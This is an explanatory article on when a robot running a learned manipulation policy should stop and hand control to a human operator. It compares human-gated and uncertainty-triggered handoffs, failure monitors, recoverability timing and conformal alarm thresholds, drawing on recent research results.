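# When a Robot Should Stop and Hand Control to a Human Operator

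## What a handoff is and why its timing is hard

Robot manipulation is the branch of robotics that deals with handling physical objects. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (Bai, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a robot's ability to perceive its environment, plan a task, generate actions and control its hands or grippers to change the world around it. For decades engineers programmed this behaviour by hand. Many current robots instead run a program that learned its movements from recordings of people doing the task. One such robot, described in *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) from the company Physical Intelligence, made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

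These robots still fail, and a person often stands by to take over when they do. On Physical Intelligence's website, a partner company describes robots that pack real orders in customers' warehouses, with a "human-in-the-loop intervention system" for when the model makes mistakes. A handoff is this transfer of control from the program to a person, called the operator, who may be on site or remote. Timing a handoff is hard because the mistake that makes a long task fail may happen many seconds before anything looks wrong.

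### How a learned policy runs a task

Roboticists call the program that controls a robot a policy. Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots* defines a policy as a mapping from inputs (the robot's state, sensor data, instructions) to robot actions. One common kind is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images, information about the robot and an instruction in words, and outputs movements. Figure, Unitree, Physical Intelligence and Nvidia all use VLAs.

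Suppose a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper has to move a cup from a table into a dish rack. The cameras take a picture. The policy receives the picture, the position of the arm and an instruction such as "put the cup in the rack", and outputs an action chunk, a short run of small movements. The arm carries out the chunk, the cameras take a new picture, and the cycle repeats until the cup is in the rack, the attempt fails or time runs out. Each attempt is called a rollout.

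While the arm carries out a chunk, new camera images don't affect its movements. It acts on an observation that gets older with every movement, which *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) calls "stale". Designers can limit the staleness by having the policy predict a long chunk and the robot execute only the beginning. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) separates the prediction horizon, the number of actions the policy generates from one observation, from the execution horizon, the number the robot carries out before the policy plans again. In the simulations in *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026), one VLA had an execution horizon of 8 steps and another of 10.

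Lazzati and colleagues write that nearly every recent large-scale robot policy uses chunks, and that in a range of settings chunks beat computing one new action at each step. Part of the reason is how people move. On a set of 90 simulated tasks, the observation from ten steps earlier predicted a demonstrator's action better than the current one did. But success rates can fall when a robot runs many actions without a new observation. *Mamba-based Selective State Space Modeling Improves the Accuracy-Complexity Tradeoff of SmolVLA Vision-Language-Action* (2026) reports that a small VLA, tested on 40 simulated tasks, succeeded 75.9% of the time with a new observation after every action, 71.0% with one after every 25 actions, and 53.9% when it ran all 50 actions of a chunk. At 30 actions a second, 50 actions last about 1.7 seconds, which is long enough for a cup to slip.

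### Why small errors build up

Lazzati and colleagues describe behavioural cloning, the standard way to train such a policy. It trains the policy to match the actions of human demonstrators in the same situations. The demonstrations are mostly successes, so the data contain many examples of doing the task correctly and few of anything else.

Suppose the gripper closes a centimetre to one side of the cup's middle. The demonstrators gripped it in the middle, so few if any training pictures show the cup hanging this way. The policy still outputs a movement, most likely one that followed the most similar pictures, and the arm lifts the cup and swings towards the rack. The cup is off balance and tilts slightly. The next picture is a little less like the training data, so the next movement fits the situation a little less well, and the tilt grows. Roboticists call this compounding error, and Amin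 and colleagues treat it as a known weakness of policies that learn by imitation.

Losses mount fast in a long task. If a task has ten steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, all ten succeed in 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of rollouts. Even this is optimistic for the cup, because it assumes that each successful step leaves the next one with its full 95% chance. Lifting the badly gripped cup counts as a success but makes every later step less likely to work. Le Fil Robotique's *Résoudre la manipulation mobile* (2026), a French news site's machine-written summary of a study from Peking University, reports that a VLA reached 80% on single manipulation skills but 19% on tasks that chained such skills together while the robot also moved about. If the skills' success rates simply multiplied, it would take seven or eight skills in a row to bring 80% down that far.

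Within a step, the outcome depends on whether an error grows or shrinks from one movement to the next. An error that grows by a tenth at each movement is about 17 times as large after 30 movements, while one that shrinks by a tenth has almost vanished. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that, if the physical system is stable without feedback, sufficiently long chunks keep the total error bounded however long the task lasts. Without chunking, the error in the same system can grow exponentially. The proof doesn't establish how often real tasks meet its condition, which Goyal (2026) tested in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*. Goyal injected small errors into the actions of policies on twelve manipulation tasks and measured how the errors changed, both when the robot replayed the rest of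 its chunk and when the policy replanned. States in which the error clearly shrank were rare. Growth was common where the measurement was conclusive, and replanning rarely turned growth into clear shrinkage. This is one researcher's result, limited to states where the rate was measurable, but it is evidence against expecting a policy to correct its own errors just by taking new pictures often enough.

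A robot can be failing while each of its movements still looks reasonable to the person supervising it. Once it has gripped a cup, lifting the cup and swinging towards the rack are the right things to do. But if this policy has never learned to put a cup down and grip it again, a bad grip has already doomed the rollout, even if every later movement resembles a successful demonstration. *RESETTLE* (2026) documents failures of this sort. Its system samples several proposed movements and starts a recovery when they disagree. In some failed rollouts the proposals agreed throughout, so no recovery started. In another, a bowl hit a drawer and fell, and the recovery started only after the arm had moved on. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, June 2026), a survey of long robotic manipulation tasks, makes the general point that unsafe continuations often look plausible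 locally until accumulated drift has made recovery impossible.

### The stages of a handoff

A handoff starts when a person watching or a monitor detects the tilted cup. A monitor is a component that scores the running rollout for signs of failure and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The robot may then hold, waiting in a state where things do not get worse. To take over, the operator has to notice the alarm, work out what is wrong and get command of the arm. The handoff ends when control returns to the policy.

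Each stage of a handoff takes time. *Recova* (2026), a system that lets a robot attempt its own recovery before calling an operator, checks whether to intervene every 300 control steps, or ten seconds. The robot keeps moving during these checks, and a grip that starts to fail just after one may go unnoticed for almost ten seconds. If the robot has learned a suitable recovery, it then gets one attempt of at most 50 seconds, and the operator takes control if that fails.

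Before returning control, the operator has to leave the scene in a state from which the policy can continue, which in practice means one that resembles its training data. If the operator rescues the cup but leaves it upside down on the table, the policy may well be unable to finish the task. *Recova* handles the equivalent problem after its own recovery attempts by keeping the robot still while it checks the scene, and it accepts any arrangement equivalent to the starting one without requiring exact positions.

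### The timing condition

The recoverability horizon is the last moment at which a given kind of help can still save the task with a stated probability. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, who define it for simulated robots, stress that it depends on the available help and the time remaining for the task as well as the robot's state. The badly gripped cup has a later horizon if a skilled operator can step in than if the policy carries on alone. The horizon can pass without any visible sign. In the simulated failures where a horizon existed for a policy left to itself, it came a median of 34 steps before the object dropped.

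For a handoff to work, the operator has to be in control by the horizon:

alarm time + takeover delay ≤ recoverability horizon

In an invented timeline for the cup, the gripper closes off centre at second 0, and the cup leaves the table at second 2. It begins to turn between the fingers at second 6, then hits the edge of the rack and falls at second 9. An operator who has control by second 6 can usually lower the cup and grip it again, but one who takes over later usually cannot, so the horizon for this kind of help is second 6. If a remote operator needs four seconds to take over, the alarm has to come by second 2, when the cup has only just left the table and the only evidence of trouble is a grip one centimetre off centre. An alarm at second 5 would be too late, even though the cup is still in the gripper, because the operator would take control at second 9, just as the cup falls.

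A hold changes this calculation. If the robot responds to the alarm at second 5 by setting the cup down, which takes one second, the cup is on the table at second 6 and will be just as safe there ten minutes later. The robot still has to reach the hold before the horizon, but after that, a slow operator only delays the task.

Freezing the arm in mid-air does not save a cup that has begun to slip, because gravity keeps pulling on the cup while the robot waits for help. Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026), in *PREFAIL*, studied a robot arm that carries a box at top speed on a flat plate without gripping it. They replayed the same movement, triggered the emergency stop at different moments, and found the latest stop that keeps the box on the plate. After that moment, the box's inertia carries it over the edge even if the arm stops. When a cup is held off centre but is not yet slipping,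 waiting in mid-air is safe as long as friction holds, but a camera gives little warning before the cup slips.

So how well "stop and wait for a person" works depends on the state in which the robot stops. A robot that can put things down can pause safely during much of a task like this one, but a robot halfway through pouring a liquid may not be able to.

### Two ways to get it wrong

An alarm can come too late, either after the horizon or so close to it that the operator cannot take over in time. It can also be a false alarm, raised in a rollout that would have succeeded if left alone. For example, many cups gripped a centimetre off centre still reach the rack. Calling an operator for each of them uses up that person's attention and delays the work, and Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues point out that an unnecessary intervention can also disrupt a rollout that was going fine.

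For any given monitor, reducing one of the two errors increases the other. Lowering the threshold triggers the alarm earlier, perhaps at second 2, when it is still useful, but also flags more of the harmless off-centre grips. Raising the threshold interrupts the operator less often but delays the alarm towards the moment when the cup is visibly falling. A better monitor makes this trade-off less severe but doesn't remove it, because at second 2 the grips that will fail may look almost the same as those that will hold.

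Researchers have no settled rule for striking this balance. Kim and colleagues list "immature uncertainty-triggered intervention" among the persistent gaps in the field. They find no systematic account of which warning signal should lead to which response. A well-calibrated failure alarm may justify stopping, backing up or handing off, without indicating which of these the situation needs. Kim and colleagues rate the evidence for methods that adapt or restore a task during execution, including handoffs, as empirical, meaning that it consists of results observed in particular test settings, without a formal or statistical guarantee. Their review covers work up to April 2026. *PREFAIL* and *RESCUE*, which both measure when help stops being useful, came out later.

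Researchers and companies defend five positions on when a robot should hand over control. They disagree mainly about whether alarms come in time and are worth acting on, whether a person can take over fast enough, and how many robots one person can cover.

- A person watches the robot and takes over on their own judgement, an arrangement that roboticists call human-gated and that Amin and colleagues used to collect corrections for training.
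- The system itself starts the handoff (which makes it robot-gated) when a measure of the policy's uncertainty crosses a threshold, for instance when a VLA spreads its probability over many possible next actions.
- The robot stops on an estimate of whether the task can still be saved, with the aim of stopping before the recoverability horizon passes.
- Designers fix the handoff points in advance, at steps that they know to demand more precision than the policy has, such as fitting a part into a tight opening.
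- The robot first tries to recover by itself, as in *Recova*, and calls a person only when that fails.

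## The case for letting a watching person decide

The main argument for human-gated control is that the operator watching the robot knows things about the task that are unavailable to both the policy and a monitor using the same cameras.

Suppose that in the cup task the rack is already full. The gripper closes where the demonstrators closed theirs and the arm moves as usual, so a monitor that compares the rollout with successful ones may have little evidence of a problem until the cup hits another cup. An operator can see that the rack is full before the arm moves. They also know how bad a failure would be. A 10% chance of a drop is probably acceptable for a plastic cup but not for a full glass, yet a monitor that estimates the probability of failure gives both the same score unless its designers have accounted for severity. An operator can also supervise a new task before anyone has collected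 enough failed rollouts to set a threshold.

Some of this advantage depends on where the operator is. A remote operator who sees only the robot's camera feed still knows what glasses and full racks are, but can't notice someone reaching in from outside the frame.

### Where human gating comes from

The usual reference point is a driving study, *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), which tried to fix a problem with an earlier training method called DAgger. DAgger runs a half-trained policy, collects the expert's preferred action in each state the policy reaches, adds these to the training data and retrains. This targets compounding error directly, because the new data come from situations that the policy's own mistakes lead to. But at every time step, DAgger chooses at random, with weighted odds, whether the expert's action or the policy's action takes effect. Kelly and colleagues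 argued that this makes the controls seem to lag, so the expert overcorrects, as pilots sometimes do when an aircraft responds strangely, and the recorded corrections get worse.

Their replacement for the coin was the expert, who takes over on their own judgement and keeps full control until they hand it back:

action = g(x) × human's action in x + (1 − g(x)) × policy's action given o

Here g(x) is 1 when the person considers the state x unsafe and 0 otherwise. The two inputs are deliberately different, since x is the whole situation and o is the part of it that the policy's sensors pick up. Only the stretches with g = 1 go into the training data.

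On a real car driving among simulated obstacles, the policy trained this way had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and one road departure, and plain behavioural cloning had one collision and six departures. Kelly and colleagues treat these results as only promising because they had so little driving data. They also say the method can be used only if the expert can quickly recognise an unsafe situation and react to it.

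A person's takeovers can also help calibrate an automatic warning. At each takeover, Kelly and colleagues' software logged how much the outputs of several separately trained copies of the policy differed. They averaged the last quarter of these readings to get a threshold. In simulation, the finished policy collided about 12 times as often when it started from a state above the threshold as from one below it.

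### The loop, step by step

In *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training*, Moletta, Welle and colleagues (2025) used a four-step loop to apply human gating to robot arms at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm.

1. The policy runs. It has learned from a small set of demonstrations, 20 in this study. An operator stands by with a virtual-reality controller, while the software keeps the most recent camera images and arm positions in a buffer.
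2. When the robot reaches a bad state, or seems about to, the operator presses a trigger. This overrides the policy at once, and the arm follows the controller.
3. The software saves the contents of the buffer, so that the moments before the takeover are in the record too, and then everything the operator does. Releasing the trigger returns control to the policy.
4. The team retrains the policy on the old demonstrations plus the new corrections, and the loop starts again.

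To test the method, Moletta and colleagues trained policies on equal numbers of recordings, either all full demonstrations or 20 demonstrations plus takeovers. The tasks were scooping rice from one bowl to another for 45 seconds, putting a pen in a box and folding trousers. For the last two, they trained separate policies for a camera on the arm and a camera overlooking the scene.

| Task (camera) | 40 demonstrations | 20 + 20 takeovers | 60 demonstrations | 20 + 40 takeovers |
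|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice scooped (arm) | 19.8 g | 35.4 g | 41.0 g | 49.2 g |
| Pen in box (arm) | 60% | 100% | 60% | 90% |
| Pen in box (scene) | 40% | 90% | 70% | 100% |
| Trousers (arm) | 57.5% | 70% | 70% | 82.5% |
| Trousers (scene) | 45% | 70% | 70% | 80% |

The policies trained with takeovers did better in all ten comparisons, though each figure comes from only ten trials, so the gap between 60% and 100% on the pen task is four attempts. The takeovers were also shorter than the demonstrations. For rice scooping, 20 demonstrations and 40 takeovers came to 466 seconds of recording, against 869 seconds for 60 demonstrations. The 466 seconds leave out the time the operator spent watching, which is the main burden of human gating. The experiment shows that corrections help more than extra demonstrations, but it gives little evidence about whether the operator's timing was good, because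 it had no condition in which something other than the operator chose when to take over.

Moletta and colleagues looked at whether a number could help the operator decide. They measured how far the robot's current observation lay from its training data, using the Mahalanobis distance. In one rice trial with the weakest policy, the distance peaked at about 160 when the spoon had moved outside the target bowl and the robot was stuck, a failure anyone watching could already see. Two better policies started at around 40 and stayed far below the weak one. But the distance also jumped at the end of their trials, probably because the arm stopped abruptly and shook the camera. Moletta and colleagues left the decision with the operator and suggested the distance as a possible aid.

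### Corrections at Physical Intelligence

Human gating is now a common way to collect training data. *DeMaVLA* (2026), for example, describes a cloth-folding system whose operator steps in when the robot enters an unsafe, unstable or clearly suboptimal state and guides it back to a valid one. Amin and colleagues used the same kind of loop for π\*0.6, which also learned from the robot's unassisted practice.

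In each round of box assembly, the team collected 600 autonomous attempts and 360 in which an operator intervened. For folding varied laundry the figures were 450 and 287, and for making espresso 414 and 429. The whole episode, including the robot's part, can go into the training data. The team sorts the robot's own actions into good and bad with a value function, a model that estimates how far the robot is from finishing the task. It marks all of the operator's corrections as good without this test.

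On espresso and varied laundry, successful completions per hour more than doubled compared with a policy trained on demonstrations alone, and the failure rate roughly halved. These gains come from corrections and practice together, and the main comparison doesn't separate their effects. For T-shirts and shorts, Amin and colleagues used practice alone, and two rounds of 300 autonomous attempts raised throughput by 50%. They explain that corrections became hard to provide as the robot came close to the operator's own speed.

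Amin and colleagues acknowledge the limits of the person's role. They write that an intervention is "a disruptive event" and that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. In their public summary, they add that corrections are only as good as a person's ability to spot the right moment to step in. This is hard when a failure shows up long after its cause. In their example, the robot picks up the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the ground coffee, at the wrong angle, and struggles much later to fit it into the machine. An operator who takes over at the insertion would teach the robot to rescue a bad insertion, but not to avoid the bad grasp that caused it. Amin and colleagues therefore use corrections to fix large mistakes and practice to refine the rest.

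This is a good reply for training, where a ruined espresso does little harm, but it doesn't settle whether a watching person is a good safeguard in deployment. The results from Moletta et al. and Amin et al. measure how well the policy performs after retraining, not the share of failing rollouts that the operator saved at the time.

### Learning when a person would step in

The drawback of human gating is that somebody has to watch all the time. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) tried to keep the person's judgement without the constant watching. Their system, AIM, learns a score for each state-action pair that should be high where an expert would intervene.

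AIM starts with one or two rollouts in which the expert watches and intervenes freely. From the states in which the expert acted, it trains the score towards two targets:

score(state, expert's action) → −1

score(state, policy's action) → +1, if the two actions differ by more than ε

A second training term pulls each state's score towards the highest score available in the next state, slightly discounted. High scores therefore spread backwards from the states where the expert intervened to the states that led there, which is meant to make the system call for help before the mistake. After the warm-up, the system calls the expert whenever the score of the policy's proposed action exceeds the 95th percentile of scores over the states the policy has visited. The expert then keeps control until the policy's proposed action is within ε of their own, where ε is the average squared difference between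 the two actions over the corrections so far. Training of both the policy and the score continues throughout.

Cai and colleagues compare this with methods that call the expert when the policy seems uncertain. Ensemble-DAgger trains several copies of the policy and calls the expert when their actions vary by more than a fixed amount. Thrifty-DAgger combines a measure of novelty with an estimate of risk. The objection to both is that a policy's uncertainty may not match its error. In one driving example, the car in front suddenly turned right and the expert judged it necessary to intervene, but the uncertainty estimate gave no warning. In another, the estimate triggered a call for help on a curve that the policy could already handle. The AIM score follows the gap between the policy's actions and the expert's, so it should fall as the policy improves.

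The main test was a driving simulator with heavy traffic, where the learned policies drove on maps they had not seen in training. Each method was limited to 2,000 time steps involving the expert. AIM's policy then reached its destination in 82% of test drives, close to the 84% of the expert that taught it. HG-DAgger reached 61%, Ensemble-DAgger 60% and Thrifty-DAgger 58%. HG-DAgger is human-gated, so every step counts toward the limit because the expert is watching. It therefore had 2,000 steps of driving and about 900 expert actions to learn from, while AIM had 7,700 steps and 1,900 expert actions. Counting steps this way is fair if attention is the scarce resource, but the result can't show that AIM picks better moments for the expert to step in than a person who watches.

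The comparison with the two uncertainty methods is cleaner because all three used about the same number of expert actions. In a second test, a grid world where an agent opens a series of doors to reach a goal, AIM succeeded 63% of the time after 400 expert actions. Thrifty-DAgger succeeded 42% of the time and Ensemble-DAgger 38%, each after 2,000. Removing the backward-spreading term cut AIM's success on the driving task from 82% to 57%, so looking ahead seems to help a lot.

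However, no person took part in these experiments, which Cai and colleagues list as a limitation. The "expert" was a trained neural network. In the warm-up rollouts, it intervened whenever the policy's action differed enough from its own. Neither task involved handling objects.

### When people actually step in

Real people follow a different rule. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight participants supervise a simulated robot arm on three manipulation tasks, for 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. They separately trained a strong reference policy for each task and a value function, which let them score how good each state and action was.

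They first checked whether people step in when the robot makes a bad move. They compared the value of the policy's action with that of the reference policy's action, and this ratio was nearly the same at the moments of takeover as at other times. What did set takeovers apart was progress over the preceding steps. People tended to step in after the value had stopped rising or had begun to drop. Teegavarapu and colleagues turn this into a simple model, in which a person intervenes with one probability if

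value now − value k steps ago < δ

and with another probability otherwise. When they used this model in place of people to rank six learning methods, the order matched the ranking from real users exactly. A model based on single bad actions agreed less well.

This finding is a problem for the claim that a person can step in before anything measurable goes wrong. In the cup task, it suggests that many operators would take over when the cup stopped getting closer to the rack or began to turn in the gripper, several seconds after the bad grip. But the evidence comes from only eight people, who were supervising a robot that was still learning, in a simulation where waiting did no damage. Someone watching a competent robot carry a full glass might well act sooner. The value function also came from a reference policy that could already do the task, so a monitor on a new task wouldn't have that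 score.

The finding is a bigger problem for AIM, which learned to imitate a simulated expert who reacts to single actions. These participants did not follow that kind of rule. It is still unclear whether AIM's score could be trained to reflect a habit that depends on the last several seconds.

Teegavarapu and colleagues also found that people's corrections were worse than their ordinary demonstrations, which casts doubt on Amin and colleagues' practice of marking every correction as good. *Q-OIL* instead gives the learning algorithm a small bonus for trying what the person did, without forcing it to copy them. On a real two-armed robot that had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a bag, this raised the full completion rate to 50% over 30 attempts. The best competing method, which partly imitates the corrections, never finished the task.

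### Attention, delay and differences between people

Human gating requires constant attention, which people can't always sustain. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) observed that people supervising a simulated car sometimes didn't react in time, waited to see if the car would recover from a mistake, or took over too late to prevent a crash. They also expect delays to grow as the policy improves, because the person comes to trust it. If so, supervision will be weakest when failures are rare.

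Late corrections teach a robot how to recover from a crisis but not how to avoid one. Researchers measured the effect of delay on training with a simulated humanoid robot and a simulated expert, which let them control the timing. With equal amounts of correction data, HG-DAgger earned an average reward of 4,165 when the expert intervened early and 3,343 when it intervened late. Rollouts also ended early about three times as often with late intervention.

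People who favour letting the watching person decide have two replies to the problem of late takeovers. The first is to ask the person afterwards how late they were. Zhu and colleagues use a four-point scale, from a minor mistake to a takeover that came too late, and use the ratings to train a cost function that penalises the states leading up to an intervention. On a simulated highway, this cut the share of drives that ended in a crash or off the road from 85% with HG-DAgger to 34%. At an intersection with an unprotected left turn, the share fell only from 45% to 40%. The second reply is to keep a record of the recent past. The system in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) stores the last five seconds of the robot's state, and an operator who takes over can select an earlier point in that window. This can make up for slow reactions when only the robot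 is out of place, but it can't undo changes to other objects, such as a dropped cup.

People also differ in when they step in, and novices tend to do so earlier than experienced users. *I3L* (2026) had three operators each supervise a robot hanging mugs, for three rounds of 25 attempts. After the first round, one operator had been in control 34.6% of the time and the other two about 16%. By the end, the cumulative shares had fallen to 19.9%, 11.8% and 14.7%. Supporters can point out that the loop reduced the work of all three operators despite their different habits. But those differences make the number of interventions an unreliable measure of how well a robot works. For instance, Physical Intelligence reports that adding a partner's data to the training of a laundry robot halved the interventions per load. That is good evidence of improvement only if the operators kept to the same standard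 before and after.

A learned substitute for the watching person, such as AIM, would at least be consistent, but it inherits any gaps in the expert's corrections. After the warm-up, the expert acts only when the score is high enough to trigger a handover. If the policy starts to make a kind of mistake that the expert never corrected, and the score stays low, nobody takes over, so the training data gain no example that could raise the score next time. The backward-spreading term doesn't help, because it can only spread scores from states that the expert has already corrected. And since the score has the same inputs as the policy, it can't reproduce a decision that a person based on something outside the robot's view.

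One way to cover these gaps is to keep a human operator alongside the learned agent. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), the agent decides when to intervene, chooses the corrective movement and returns control to the policy, but an operator can still take over for safety. This only works while someone is watching, so it requires at least some of the attention the agent was meant to save.

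## The case for letting the robot ask when it is unsure

Supporters of robot-gated handoffs want to remove the need for a person to watch the robot. They argue that the numbers a learned policy computes while choosing its next movement tend to change when the robot gets into trouble. If a monitor checks those numbers at every action chunk, the operator is free until it raises an alarm. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) proposes the same loop of correction and retraining as human gating, except that the VLA calls the teacher when it is uncertain.

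A robot's policy has no built-in measure of uncertainty, so researchers have to choose a quantity they can compute while the policy runs and then show that it rises in rollouts that fail.

### Four signals a monitor can use

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over possible movements. Some VLAs write a movement as a string of tokens, which are codes from a fixed vocabulary, and give every code a probability before picking one. The entropy of that choice is

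H = −Σ p log p

summed over the vocabulary. When one code has nearly all the probability, H is close to 0. When four codes share it equally, H is about 1.4.

Many other policies turn random noise into a movement and have no such table of probabilities. For these, *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces a monitor called FIPER. It draws a batch of action chunks for the same picture, sorts the predicted hand positions into bins and measures the entropy of the bins. FIPER uses entropy rather than variance because a good policy may have two good options. Suppose half the demonstrators gripped the cup from the left and half from the right, and either grip is fine. The samples then form two tight clusters far apart, which gives them high variance but low entropy.

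A second signal is unfamiliarity, or how far the current scene is from those the policy handled well. FIPER measures this with two small networks. One has random, frozen weights, and the other learns to copy its output on scenes from successful rollouts. The copy is less accurate on unfamiliar scenes, so the gap between the two outputs can serve as a score. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares nine scores that need data only from successful rollouts, most of which measure unfamiliarity. The best one uses a network that turns ordinary scenes into something close to standard random noise. Unfamiliar scenes produce outputs whose size would be unlikely for such noise.

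Action chunks provide a third signal. When the robot carries out only the beginning of each chunk, the unused part overlaps in time with the start of the next chunk. If the old chunk moves the cup to the left of the rack and the new one moves it to the right, something may be wrong.

The fourth signal is the model's internal activations. *SAFE* (2025) feeds the activations of a VLA's last layer to a small classifier that outputs a failure score. It found that when a VLA was failing, its activations gathered in the same region regardless of the task. Unlike most of the other scores, this one requires failed rollouts for training.

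These signals take different amounts of time to compute. *SAFE* reports that drawing ten action samples instead of one made one VLA 1.5 times slower and another 2.2 times slower. The classifier took less than a millisecond.

### INSIGHT and the price of a label

Karli and colleagues tested whether token probabilities can tell a robot when to call for help. Their policy was π0-FAST, a VLA that writes movements as tokens. They fine-tuned it for a robot arm in a toy kitchen, then took four numbers from every token it produced:

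- the entropy of the choice
- how improbable the chosen token was
- an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, the kind that comes from ambiguity in the data
- an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from gaps in what the model has learned

A small transformer with about 300,000 parameters takes these numbers for one whole chunk and outputs the probability that the robot needs help at that step.

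The transformer needs examples of steps where help was needed, and Karli and colleagues compared two ways of getting them. For step labels, an annotator looked at each picture with the movement the policy proposed, and marked "needs help" if the movement did nothing for the task. This is slow work and partly a matter of opinion. Episode labels record only whether the rollout succeeded. To learn from those, the model combines its step scores into one score for the rollout:

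rollout score = (1/λ) log Σ exp(λ × step score), with λ = 6

This behaves much like taking the highest step score, so one high score is enough to predict failure. The method assumes that the robot never needed help in a successful rollout and needed it at least once in a failed one.

The team recorded 160 rollouts of four tasks, such as lifting a carrot and putting a pot in the sink, under conditions like those in training, and another 469 with objects in new positions or objects the policy had never seen. They measured when and how often each monitor called for help, and compared the two transformers with a simple entropy threshold.

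| Monitor | First call in a failed rollout | Calls per successful rollout | Steps flagged, successes | Steps flagged, failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, step labels | step 5.6 | 0.71 | 4.7% | 47.2% |
| Transformer, episode labels | step 7.9 | 0.12 | 0.8% | 10.5% |
| Entropy threshold | step 6.9 | 0.46 | 3.1% | 11.8% |

The figures imply rollouts of about 15 steps. Training on step labels made the first call come more than two steps earlier, but it produced about six times as many calls in successful rollouts. An operator who covers several robots would notice the extra calls. Karli and colleagues leave the choice to whoever deploys the robot, depending on whether safety or fewer interruptions matters more.

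The pattern across a chunk's tokens was much more informative than a single summary number. Under familiar conditions, the step-label transformer agreed with the annotator on 89% of steps, while the entropy threshold agreed on 48%, no better than guessing. *SAFE* also found that simple token scores were weak predictors of failure. It measured them by AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a random failure above a random success, so 0.5 is chance. Their AUROC averaged between 0.48 and 0.56 on tasks that the tuning data covered, and between 0.54 and 0.62 on new tasks.

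New conditions hurt the better monitor too. In the 469 shifted rollouts, the share of help-needed steps that the step-label transformer caught fell from 78% to 43%, and the episode-label version's share fell from 19% to 10%. This is a problem for the whole approach, because a robot most needs to ask in an unfamiliar kitchen. Transfer was better in another test, on 500 simulated rollouts of a separately fine-tuned copy of the policy. A transformer trained with step labels on all the real-robot data classified 82% of those rollouts correctly, compared with 94% for one trained on the simulated data. All these results compare the monitors' calls with labels and don't measure how many tasks an operator would have saved by answering.

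### How high is too high

Each of these signals is a number, so someone has to choose the threshold that triggers an alarm. Most of these monitors set it with conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs only a set of recorded successes.

Suppose a team records 99 successful rollouts of the cup task and notes the peak score of each, the highest value the monitor reached. They sort the 99 peaks and set the threshold at the 95th smallest. If conditions haven't changed, the peak of the next successful rollout is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the combined ordering. It crosses the threshold only if it lands in one of the top five places, so at most about 5% of successful rollouts set off a false alarm.

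In general, with n successes and a tolerated false alarm rate δ, the threshold is the k-th smallest peak, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

and here k = 100 × 0.95 = 95.

The peak matters because the monitor checks many times in a rollout. If a team instead allowed a 5% false alarm rate at each of 50 checks, and the checks were independent, about 92% of successful rollouts would have at least one false alarm. Guaranteeing a lower false alarm rate also takes more data. With ten successful rollouts, k would exceed ten for any δ below 1/11, so the method can't guarantee a false alarm rate under about 9%. The 5% is an average over the sets of 99 rollouts the team might have recorded. For one particular set, the true rate will typically be between 3% and 7%.

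A common variant lets the threshold change during the rollout, since scores often start low and climb. Both Xu et al. and *SAFE* use this kind of threshold, which comes with a similar guarantee.

The guarantee depends on new rollouts resembling the recorded ones. A bumped camera, evening light or a different brand of cup can break it without anyone noticing. Retraining the policy can also break it, and the scheme's purpose is to collect corrections and retrain, so the threshold has to be recalibrated on new successful rollouts after every round.

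The guarantee also covers only one of the two errors. A monitor that produced random numbers would meet the 5% limit but catch only about 5% of failures. The guarantee doesn't cover timing either, so an alarm after the cup hits the floor counts the same as one at the bad grip. Römer and colleagues say that their result concerns successes, and that a matching result for failures would need recorded failures.

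A team that has examples of failures can instead set thresholds to limit how many cases needing help the robot misses. Karli and colleagues did this for their baselines, aiming to miss no more than 20% of such cases. In one test under familiar conditions, the thresholds set from step labels caught every failed rollout because they flagged every rollout, including the successes, and 45% of those flags were correct.

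### What the monitors catch

FIPER raises an alarm only when unfamiliarity and entropy, each summed over a short recent window, are both high. Römer and colleagues reason that a policy can often cope with a strange scene, and that a brief spread in its possible actions is normal, but that the two together usually mean trouble. They tested this on three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair, deliberately changing details such as block size. They set the thresholds using 50 successful runs per simulated task and 10 per real task.

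They also tried raising an alarm when either score was high, and tested several kinds of threshold. "Detection time" is how far into the maximum rollout length the alarm came.

| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes left alone | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both scores are high | constant, guaranteed | 59% | 87% | 45% |
| both scores are high | band, guaranteed | 72% | 84% | 47% |
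| both scores are high | separate for each moment, no guarantee | 91% | 65% | 30% |
| either score is high | constant, guaranteed | 93% | 43% | 20% |
| either score is high | separate for each moment, no guarantee | 100% | 5% | 2% |

Römer and colleagues report the third row as their main result, with a balanced accuracy of 0.78 (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone). This method detected failures more accurately and earlier than four rival methods, but it used a kind of threshold that the guarantee doesn't cover, and it interrupted about a third of the successes. Even the thresholds with the guarantee exceeded their false-alarm targets. The targets ranged from 1% to 10%, but the constant threshold flagged 13% of successes. A likely reason is that the test rollouts included changed conditions and the calibration rollouts did not.

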